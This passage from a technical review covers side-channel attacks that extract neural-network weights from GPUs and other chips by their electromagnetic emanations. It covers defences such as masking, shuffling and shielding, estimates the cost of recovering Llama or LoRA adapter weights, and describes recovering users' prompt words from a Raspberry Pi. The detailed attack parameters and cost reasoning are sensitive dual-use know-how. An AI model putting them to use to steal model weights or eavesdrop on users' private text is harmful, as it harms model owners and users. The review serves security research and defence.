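The number of traces is not much higher than the $p^2$ rule predicts. Seven positions give a factor of 49, which turns a few hundred traces into tens of thousands. The result therefore doesn't rule out success with a longer attack.

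The method may also be easier to break than Puškáč and colleagues estimate. They assume that an attacker has to guess all the secret multipliers together, about $2^{45}$ combinations for 20 inputs. But the first swap alone decides which product runs last. If the remainder in that swap is 0, the position is also 0, whatever the multiplier. An attacker who can read the remainder, as the paper assumes, could keep only the traces where it is 0, knowing that the first product ran last in each. With nine products, this would leave one trace in nine. The experiments used ordinary correlation analysis and did not test this attack.

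#### Delays and changing computations

Random delays change when operations run but not their order. They are easy to add, but an attacker can often undo them by aligning the traces, as Horvath and colleagues did to correct for a GPU's unstable clock.

Some newer protections change the computation. *MACPruning* (2025) skips a changing selection of operations and reports less electromagnetic leakage, with little effect on accuracy and negligible extra computation. *Parasite*, by Chabanne and colleagues, places small convolutional networks in front of the protected one and varies them between runs. The added networks slightly alter the input, so the attacker no longer knows exactly which values the weights multiply. Chabanne and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

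### Measured costs

The table compares the designs with the most detailed measurements:

| Protection | Chip and network | Running time | Extra hardware or memory | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial masking, *MaskedNet* | FPGA, binarized perceptron | 2.3 times | 2.7 times the lookup tables | Attack with 100,000 traces |
| Full masking, *BoMaNet* | FPGA, binarized perceptron | 3.5% longer | 5.4 times the lookup tables | Leakage test with 2 million traces |
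| Full masking and random start, Dubey and colleagues | FPGA, binarized perceptron | 3% longer | 4.8 times the lookup tables | Leakage test with 2 million traces |
| Masking with wrap-around arithmetic, *ModuloNET* | FPGA, binarized convolutional network | 0.5% longer | 1.9 times the lookup tables | Leakage test with 1 million traces |
| Protected shuffling, Puškáč and colleagues | Microcontroller, small perceptron | 4–10% longer | Two lists, each about the size of the largest layer | Attack with 50,000 traces |

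A clean leakage test is stronger evidence of protection than a failed attack, because leaks are easier to detect than to exploit. But the tests in the table covered only single moments, so they would miss a leak that appears only when an attacker combines the shares.

The number of traces collected also depends on how much time the researchers had. For *BoMaNet*, recording two million traces took a week and filled 28 terabytes, and each analysis took another three days. Recording a hundred million traces, a common number for masked ciphers, would have taken about a year. Attacks on GPUs have already used up to 20 million traces.

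All the FPGA designs use binary weights, so they provide little evidence about the overhead of masking 8-bit or floating-point networks. Floating-point numbers are especially hard to mask because rounding can prevent the shares from adding up to the original value. If a chip splits 0.1 into 100 and −99.9, FP16 stores the second number as −99.875, and the sum is 0.125.

### Shielding, access control and secure computation

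A metal enclosure weakens the field outside it. If it reduces the signal to a tenth and most of the noise comes from the attacker's receiver, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many traces. This could prevent an attack with a distant antenna, which already receives a weak signal. Glass does not protect as well as metal. Horvath and colleagues detected emanations from a desktop GPU through glass at a distance of one metre.

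An attacker who can open the device can remove its electromagnetic shield. He can also measure the device's power consumption, which the shield doesn't hide. Access control helps only where the owner keeps possession of the device, as in a data centre.

Secure computation would protect the weights even from someone holding the chip. With homomorphic encryption, a chip calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu doubt that small devices have enough computing power for this. The result is also encrypted, so a drone that has to act on it would need to carry the decryption key, which the attacker could target instead. Another method divides the calculation between computers that never share their secrets, but existing systems mostly assume a cloud service. Masking applies the same principle within a single chip.

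Hashemi and colleagues designed HWGN² to bring secure computation to an FPGA. It runs the network as a garbled circuit, in which random labels replace the actual bits. The design passed leakage tests for power and electromagnetic traces. Its main drawback is communication, because the chip needs new labels for every run.

### Protections on GPUs

None of these studies tested its protection on a GPU. Masking could work well there because GPU traces are so noisy. If each of two shares leaked as strongly as a partial sum on the Jetson Nano, with a correlation of about 0.0024, the correlation for their product would be at most 0.0024². An attacker would then need more than 800 billion traces by the rule of thumb $28/\rho^2$, and recording them at two million a day would take over a thousand years. An attacker who combined many positions of the kernel might need far fewer traces.

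This protection would be difficult to implement. TensorRT chooses the code that runs on the GPU, so a company would need Nvidia's help or have to write its own GPU code and give up some speed. It would also have to replace floating-point arithmetic with integers that wrap around, or find another way to split the values exactly.

Shuffling would probably add less protection, at least if it only moved work by a few clock cycles, because the GPU's scheduler already does this and it did not stop the attacks.

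## What carries over to large language models

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and each embedding contains 2,048 numbers. The model passes the input tokens' embeddings through a stack of transformer layers, 16 in this model, to predict the next token.

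A transformer layer has two parts. The first, called attention, combines information from different tokens. It starts by multiplying the list of numbers $x$ for each token by three matrices of learned weights, called projection matrices:

$$q = xW_q, \qquad k = xW_k, \qquad v = xW_v$$

The results are the token's query, key and value. The model compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each one's value to use. The second part of the transformer layer consists of dense layers, which process each token separately.

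### What stays the same

Mathematically, a projection matrix is a dense layer. Each number in $q$ is the sum of 2,048 products of a fixed weight and a varying input, which the chip adds in steps. An attacker who knows the inputs can test candidate weights against the partial sums, as with a convolutional kernel. The largest kernels in VGG-11 have 4,608 weights, so convolutional networks already involve sums this long.

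A language model's projection matrix applies the same weights to every token, just as a convolutional kernel applies the same weights to every part of an image. A single run on a prompt of 100 tokens can multiply each weight by up to 100 different inputs. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues point out that these extra products give the attacker more information about each weight, so their method of combining several moments could work here too. The model then makes another pass through the weights for each token of its answer.

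Two details should even help the attacker. Embeddings contain both positive and negative numbers, so the sign of a weight is less ambiguous than when its inputs come from a ReLU. Llama's number format also reduces the rounding problem that Qaiss and colleagues found in FP16 networks. Its weights are in bfloat16, which has eight significant bits, and the GPU adds the products in 32-bit floating point, which has 24. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so the 32-bit format can hold it exactly.

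Two neighbouring weights therefore give different products for any input other than zero. Rounding can still hide the difference when the chip adds these products to a running total, but only once the total is roughly 65,000 times as large as the product. In FP16, this starts to happen as soon as the total is larger than the product. Nvidia has not published how Tensor Cores round internally, so the real advantage may be smaller.

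### What is different

The biggest obstacle to using these attacks on language models is that the attacker has less control over the inputs. An attacker can set any pixel in an image classifier's input to any value, including zero, but can only choose the text for a language model, where each token has its own fixed set of 2,048 numbers. Choosing different tokens provides plenty of variety, but the attacker can't change one number while holding the others constant. The Tensor Core attack on the Jetson Orin Nano relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues conclude that such chosen-input attacks won't work on language models.

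Tensor Cores add several products at once. On an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop card, the instruction that Llama 3.2 1B uses in its first layer adds eight products before it stores the result. Each stored sum therefore introduces eight unknown weights, compared with four in the small network on the Orin Nano.

Language models are also deeper than convolutional networks. Qaiss and colleagues note that GPT-3 has 96 transformer layers and PaLM has 118, while ResNet-18, on which their noise-free attack failed, has 21 layers. They consider their techniques unlikely to scale to such models. Counting layers understates the difference, because a transformer layer contains several matrix multiplications that depend on one another. Llama, though small, has four in a row per layer, which makes 64 steps to work through in order.

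The finding that deeper layers take more traces to recover comes from image classifiers, which reduce a picture to one of ten answers. A language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, so its deep layers may keep more of the variety that correlation analysis needs. The simulations don't cover language models.

The hardware is larger too. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker could locate all the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) of a desktop or data-centre GPU and scan each one with a probe. If the network occupies all of them, the attacker could use several probes in parallel, though each extra probe would add to the cost of the equipment. They expect other programs on the same GPU to add noise, but less if one network uses most of the GPU's resources.

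A server usually processes several users' requests in one batch. Larger batches were only a minor obstacle for BarraCUDA, but the researchers supplied every image in them. An attacker who sends requests to a public service knows only his own, and the others would add noise to his measurements. The largest models also run on many GPUs in guarded buildings, where he could not place a probe. The attack is therefore more relevant to small models on devices that customers can take home.

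### An antenna one metre from the GPU

Horvath and colleagues tested whether weights also leak at a distance. Their attacker first identifies the model's architecture from its emanations, then extracts the weights from the same kind of signal. The experiment assumes the first step has succeeded, which is reasonable for a published model, and ModelSpy has since shown that transformer layers can be identified with an antenna from up to six metres away. Measuring from a distance also avoids having to remove the heatsink. Placing a probe directly over the chip of an RTX 4090 requires removing it, and the card could then overheat and shut down or be damaged.

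The GPU's core clock produces a radio signal at 2,565 MHz. The researchers assume that the chip's activity changes the strength of this signal, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio signal:

$$s(t) = A(t)\cos(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

Here $f$ is the clock frequency, $\phi$ is a constant phase and $A(t)$ carries the information about the data. A software-defined radio removed the clock frequency and recorded only $A(t)$, so the researchers did not need an oscilloscope fast enough to follow the clock. The radio took four million samples per second, or about one every 640 clock cycles, so each sample combines the effects of many instructions. The memory clock radiated more strongly than the core clock, but the researchers expected the core clock's signal to depend more closely on the weights.

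The researchers placed the antenna either 25 cm from the chip, with the computer's glass panel removed, or 100 cm away with glass in between. The distance itself matters more to an eavesdropper than whether it counts as far field, which depends on what radiates. The far field is usually taken to begin at $2D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the size of the source and $\lambda$ is the wavelength, here about 12 cm. For the 2.5 cm chip, that is about 1 cm away. The researchers acknowledge that something other than the chip may radiate. If it were a 30 cm circuit board, the far field would begin at 1.5 m, and both antenna positions would be too close to be in it.

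#### Testing for a leak

The researchers first ran the same t-test as for BarraCUDA. With 300,000 traces, they detected leaks from the first weight of the query matrix and the first weight of the key matrix. The GPU processed 32 copies of the same input at once in one test and 128 in the other. The copies led to identical calculations, so their signals probably reinforced one another, whereas real requests would differ from each other.

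The traces also showed how many tokens the model generated, because each pass through the network produces a visible block of activity. An eavesdropper can therefore estimate the length of an answer without recovering any weights or words. The first block was always longer than the others. Larger batches also took longer, but not in proportion to their size.

#### Ranking three weights

For the extraction test, the researchers targeted the eighth weight in each of the three projection matrices and assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven. The stored sum then contained only one unknown weight, with 5,106 candidate values. They recorded two million traces from 100 cm away through glass, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the traces for each input. As in their near-field attack, they predicted the combined leakage of all the sums in a warp that depend on the weight.

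The true weight ranked 0 (the top candidate) in the query matrix, 4 in the key matrix and 11 in the value matrix. A random ranking would put the right value in the top 12 about once in 425 attempts, so the results are good evidence of a leak. But the attack identified only the query weight. For the other two, an attacker would have a shortlist and no way to tell which candidate was right.

Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by less than 1%, so choosing a neighbour of the true value from the shortlist might hardly affect the model, but a value with the wrong sign would affect it. The paper doesn't report which values ranked above the true ones. It presents the three weights as examples and gives no overall success rate.

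The paper gives the number of candidates as 5,106, which it describes as the number of bfloat16 values with a magnitude between $10^{-10}$ and 1, but that range contains about 8,500. The figure of 5,106 fits a lower limit of about $10^{-6}$. This discrepancy makes little difference to the difficulty of the attack, provided that the true weights lie in the smaller range.

By the rule of thumb $28/\rho^2$, two million traces are enough only if the correlation in a single trace is at least 0.0037. The estimate for the Jetson Nano was lower, at 0.0024, even though the probe was right next to the circuit. A higher value is plausible despite the greater distance, because the new leakage model adds up many sums that depend on the same weight, while the Jetson Nano estimate is for a single sum.

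With the antenna at 25 cm and no glass, one million traces gave better results than two million at 100 cm. Horvath and colleagues expect more traces to improve the results further, but they describe the experiment as a proof of concept and write that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical". The main gap is that the attacker in the experiment already knows seven of the weights. A real attacker would have to recover those seven first, and every mistake would affect the search for the eighth.

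### The 44-bit estimate

Horvath and colleagues also estimate the work for an attacker who doesn't know the other seven weights. Testing all eight 16-bit weights together would take $2^{128}$ guesses. Their estimate instead relies on holding the other inputs constant, here seven of the eight:

$$s = w_8x_8 + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i x_i}_{\text{same in every run}}$$

Guessing this constant 32-bit number together with $w_8$ means testing $5{,}106 \times 2^{32}$ combinations, or about 22 trillion. This is a little over $2^{44}$, which is why the paper's figure is 44 bits.

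The paper describes this as feasible for an attacker who has adequate computing resources and needs only a small subset of the weights. A rough calculation suggests those resources would have to be very large. On one GPU, BarraCUDA's program probably took about six minutes to make the 700 billion predictions that an FP16 weight can require. Testing 22 trillion combinations against 4,000 averaged traces means about 88 quadrillion predictions for one weight, which would take the same GPU about 17 months.

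The other seven weights in the group would be much easier to recover. Once the attacker knows $w_8$ and the constant sum, he can vary a different input and calculate the new constant for each candidate instead of guessing another 32-bit number. Even so, 17 months for every eight weights is a long time, and a newer GPU would only partly solve the problem.

The attacker cannot hold seven numbers of an embedding constant while varying the eighth, because choosing another token changes all of them. Horvath and colleagues mention that an attacker might use a laser to hold values inside the chip constant, but doubt that this would be practical. The attacker would otherwise have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* has done.

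### What quantization reveals

Quantization converts a model's weights to a format with fewer possible values, often 8-bit or 4-bit integers. It can hinder attacks that calculate weights from a model's answers, but Horvath and colleagues argue that it also gives a physical attacker some information before taking any measurements.

In a common 8-bit method, the software divides the weights into blocks and scales each block so that its largest weight, ignoring the sign, becomes 127 or −127. Suppose a block contains 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The scale factor is 127/1.2, or about 106, and the stored weights are 53, −127, 32 and 95. An attacker who knows the method and the block size therefore knows that every block contains at least one 127 or −127.

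The attacker doesn't know which weight has the extreme value or what its sign is, so the information is of little use by itself. If all 255 values from −127 to 127 were equally likely, a block of 32 weights would contain about 256 bits of information, and knowing that at least one weight is extreme would reveal about two of those bits. Real weights cluster around zero, which changes these figures, but most of the block would still be unknown.

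The rule may be more useful for detecting mistakes. For example, correlation analysis can recover a whole group of weights at half their true size. The largest weight in a block would then come out as about 64 instead of 127, so the attacker would notice the error. He would still have to recover the scale factors that convert the integers back into the original range, unless he can get them from a published version of the model.

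### Recovering only the fine-tuning

Most companies can't afford to train a large language model from scratch, so many adapt a published one. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a popular way to do this. It leaves the published matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose combined effect is added to the output:

$$y = xW + (xA)B$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it has about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and $B$ has 8 rows and 2,048 columns, so together they have only 32,768 weights. These two matrices are called adapters. Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker who already has the published model only needs to extract the adapters.

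For Llama 3.2 1B, the saving is large. Suppose a developer adds rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices of all 16 layers. The query matrix is 2,048 by 2,048 and the value matrix is 2,048 by 512, so each layer needs $8 \times (2{,}048 + 2{,}048) + 8 \times (2{,}048 + 512) = 53{,}248$ adapter weights. The whole model then has about 852,000 of them. The following times are illustrative and assume that one GPU recovers a weight every five minutes, as BarraCUDA did for INT8:

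| Target | Number of weights | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| All of Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | About 12,000 years |
| Query and value matrices in full | 84 million | About 800 years |
| Rank-8 adapters for those matrices | 852,000 | About 8 years |

Eight years of computation is affordable: it would cost about $9,000 at the price BarraCUDA estimates for a network with 5 million weights. More GPUs would shorten the wait only up to a point. Each column of $A$ has 2,048 weights, and if the attacker has to recover them in order, that takes a week. He also has to finish one layer before he can calculate the exact inputs to the next, so the 16 layers would take almost four months however many GPUs he has.

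#### Why the rate may not apply

The rate of five minutes per weight that Horvath and colleagues measured excludes profiling and the work of recording and aligning the traces. It also applies only if the attacker can isolate one 8-bit weight at a time. The attacker can't do that by choosing inputs to Llama, because its embeddings are fixed and each instruction computes eight products. If the attacker could somehow hold seven inputs constant and ran the 44-bit search once for every eight weights, recovering the adapters would take about 150,000 GPU-years instead of eight.

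The second adapter matrix, $B$, poses a further problem. At rank 8, $xA$ has only eight entries, so each output of $B$ is a sum of eight products. An instruction like the one in *Kraken* would compute all eight at once, so the attacker would never see a stored sum that depends on fewer than eight unknown weights. The attacker also has even less direct control over these eight inputs than over the embeddings.

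An attacker who knows the published model can estimate each layer's inputs well, even before recovering any adapters. But fine-tuning changes those inputs slightly, and the Hamming weight of a 32-bit sum depends on its low bits as much as its high bits. Approximate inputs would probably make many of the predicted Hamming weights wrong, so the attacker would still have to recover the adapters in order.

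*Kraken* did not test the argument on an adapted model. The three weights in the far-field experiment belong to Llama's original projection matrices, which anyone can download. Horvath and colleagues note that the argument also applies to near-field attacks, where their method works better, but the near-field experiments used a convolutional network.

#### Merging the adapters

A developer can also calculate $W + AB$ once, after training, and store the result as a single matrix. The model then gives the same answers, apart from small rounding differences, without the extra multiplications. The chip never uses $A$ or $B$ separately, so the attacker has to recover the merged weights. The example has 84 million merged weights, about 98 times as many as in the adapters.

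The attacker knows roughly what each merged weight should be, because fine-tuning usually changes the published value only a little. This shortens the list of candidates, but the remaining ones are close in value, which makes them the hardest to tell apart.

An attacker may not need to recover every merged weight. The difference between the merged and published matrices has rank 8, so eight full rows and eight full columns are normally enough to calculate the rest. For the query matrix, that is about 33,000 weights, almost the same number as in its adapters. But the calculation requires precise values, and storing a merged weight in bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%. Fine-tuning may have changed the weight by a similar amount, in which case the attacker would need many more weights to average out the rounding errors.

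Keeping adapters separate makes most sense for a service that switches between many adapted versions of one model, and such a service probably runs in a data centre. A device that runs only one version is faster if the adapter is merged into the model's weights, so the devices that are easiest to attack may often have no separate adapters to extract.

### Recovering words from a Raspberry Pi

Emanations from a language model can reveal private text even if nobody can extract its weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and held a probe to the underside of the board. They ran the model on the computer's main processor, not a GPU, and fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz.

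The researchers recorded 120,750 traces while the model answered prompts telling it to say "hello" followed by one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression". They focused on the last matrix multiplication, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score and takes about 22.5 milliseconds. They converted this part of each trace into an image of the signal's strength at each frequency over time, then trained a convolutional network, pretrained on photographs, to recognise the words from these images.

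It identified the right word in 97.2% of the test traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. Networks given raw traces reached only 5% to 7%. Accuracy was still 89.0% with 250 training traces per word instead of about 1,700, and 66.1% with 100.

A second attack estimated the 2,048 numbers that go into the last multiplication and used Llama's published weights to calculate the most likely token. It chose the correct token from the full vocabulary in 94.3% of cases when the word had appeared in the training traces. For 25 new words, the best version never ranked the correct token first but placed it among the top 100 in 67.0% of cases, which can reveal the subject of a conversation but not the exact words. An earlier version, for example, guessed words such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic".

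The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the user's prompt from the estimated numbers. The reconstructed prompts contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests, although all the original prompts had the same simple form.

These results come from favourable conditions. The training and test traces came from the same set of recordings, and the computer sent a signal that marked the relevant part of each trace. Alhalawani and colleagues expect changes in clock frequency and differences between recording sessions to make a real attack harder, and they leave GPUs to future work.

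The study provides no evidence that an attacker can recover weights. The weights were the same in every trace, so the classifier learned only how the signal changes with the word, and the second attack takes the weights as known. An input is also easier to recover than a weight in one important respect, because it affects more of the computation. A different word changes many of the 2,048 numbers going into the last multiplication, each of which affects 128,256 products, while a different weight in the same matrix changes only one product per token. The experiment is therefore closer to the recovery of MNIST images by Wei and colleagues than to BarraCUDA.

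### How later research uses the CNN results

*Kraken* takes most of its method from the earlier attacks on convolutional networks. It uses *BarraCUDA*'s test with fixed and random weights to find leaks in Llama, and ranks candidate weights by correlating predicted partial sums with the traces. It also follows the earlier attacks in testing only plausible values. *BarraCUDA* followed *CSI NN* in limiting weights to between −5 and 5, and the Llama experiment considers only weights smaller than 1.

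BarraCUDA is also the baseline for trace counts, but only in the near-field experiments, and even there the boards and conditions differ too much for a clean comparison. No CNN attack is equivalent to the far-field test, because earlier attacks from that distance recovered only architectures. Comparing the far-field test's two million traces with BarraCUDA's 20 million would be misleading. The Llama attack targeted one weight in each matrix, averaged repeated inputs and did not always find the right value.

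The threat model has changed more than the method. BarraCUDA's attacker opens the device and puts a probe next to the circuit, while *Kraken* presents a distant antenna as a weaker requirement. The antenna does require less physical access, but the attacker still has to know the inputs and repeat them hundreds of times. Qaiss and colleagues take a realistic noise level from BarraCUDA, and their results are evidence against extending the attack to language models.

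Alhalawani and colleagues cite *CSI NN*, BarraCUDA and *Kraken* as evidence that emanations can reveal a network's architecture and weights, but they attack a different target. Their attacker also needs physical access, but only measures emanations during the attack and doesn't choose what the user types. They look for leaks with the same statistical test, but use a trained classifier instead of correlation analysis because they don't need to know how any particular sum affects the signal.

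Practical guidance on protecting model weights covers much more than emanations. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues on preventing the theft of model weights. Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to that summary, the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five levels of security. It considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

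The law firm Hogan Lovells includes side-channel attacks in its account of weight theft, as a way to steal the key that gives access to the weights. This threat doesn't depend on the CNN results, because attacks on keys are decades older. Stealing the key is also much easier than recovering the weights directly, because a key is tiny and takes far fewer traces to recover. If the key protects a stored copy of the weights, an attacker who obtains both can decrypt all 1.24 billion weights at once, without errors.
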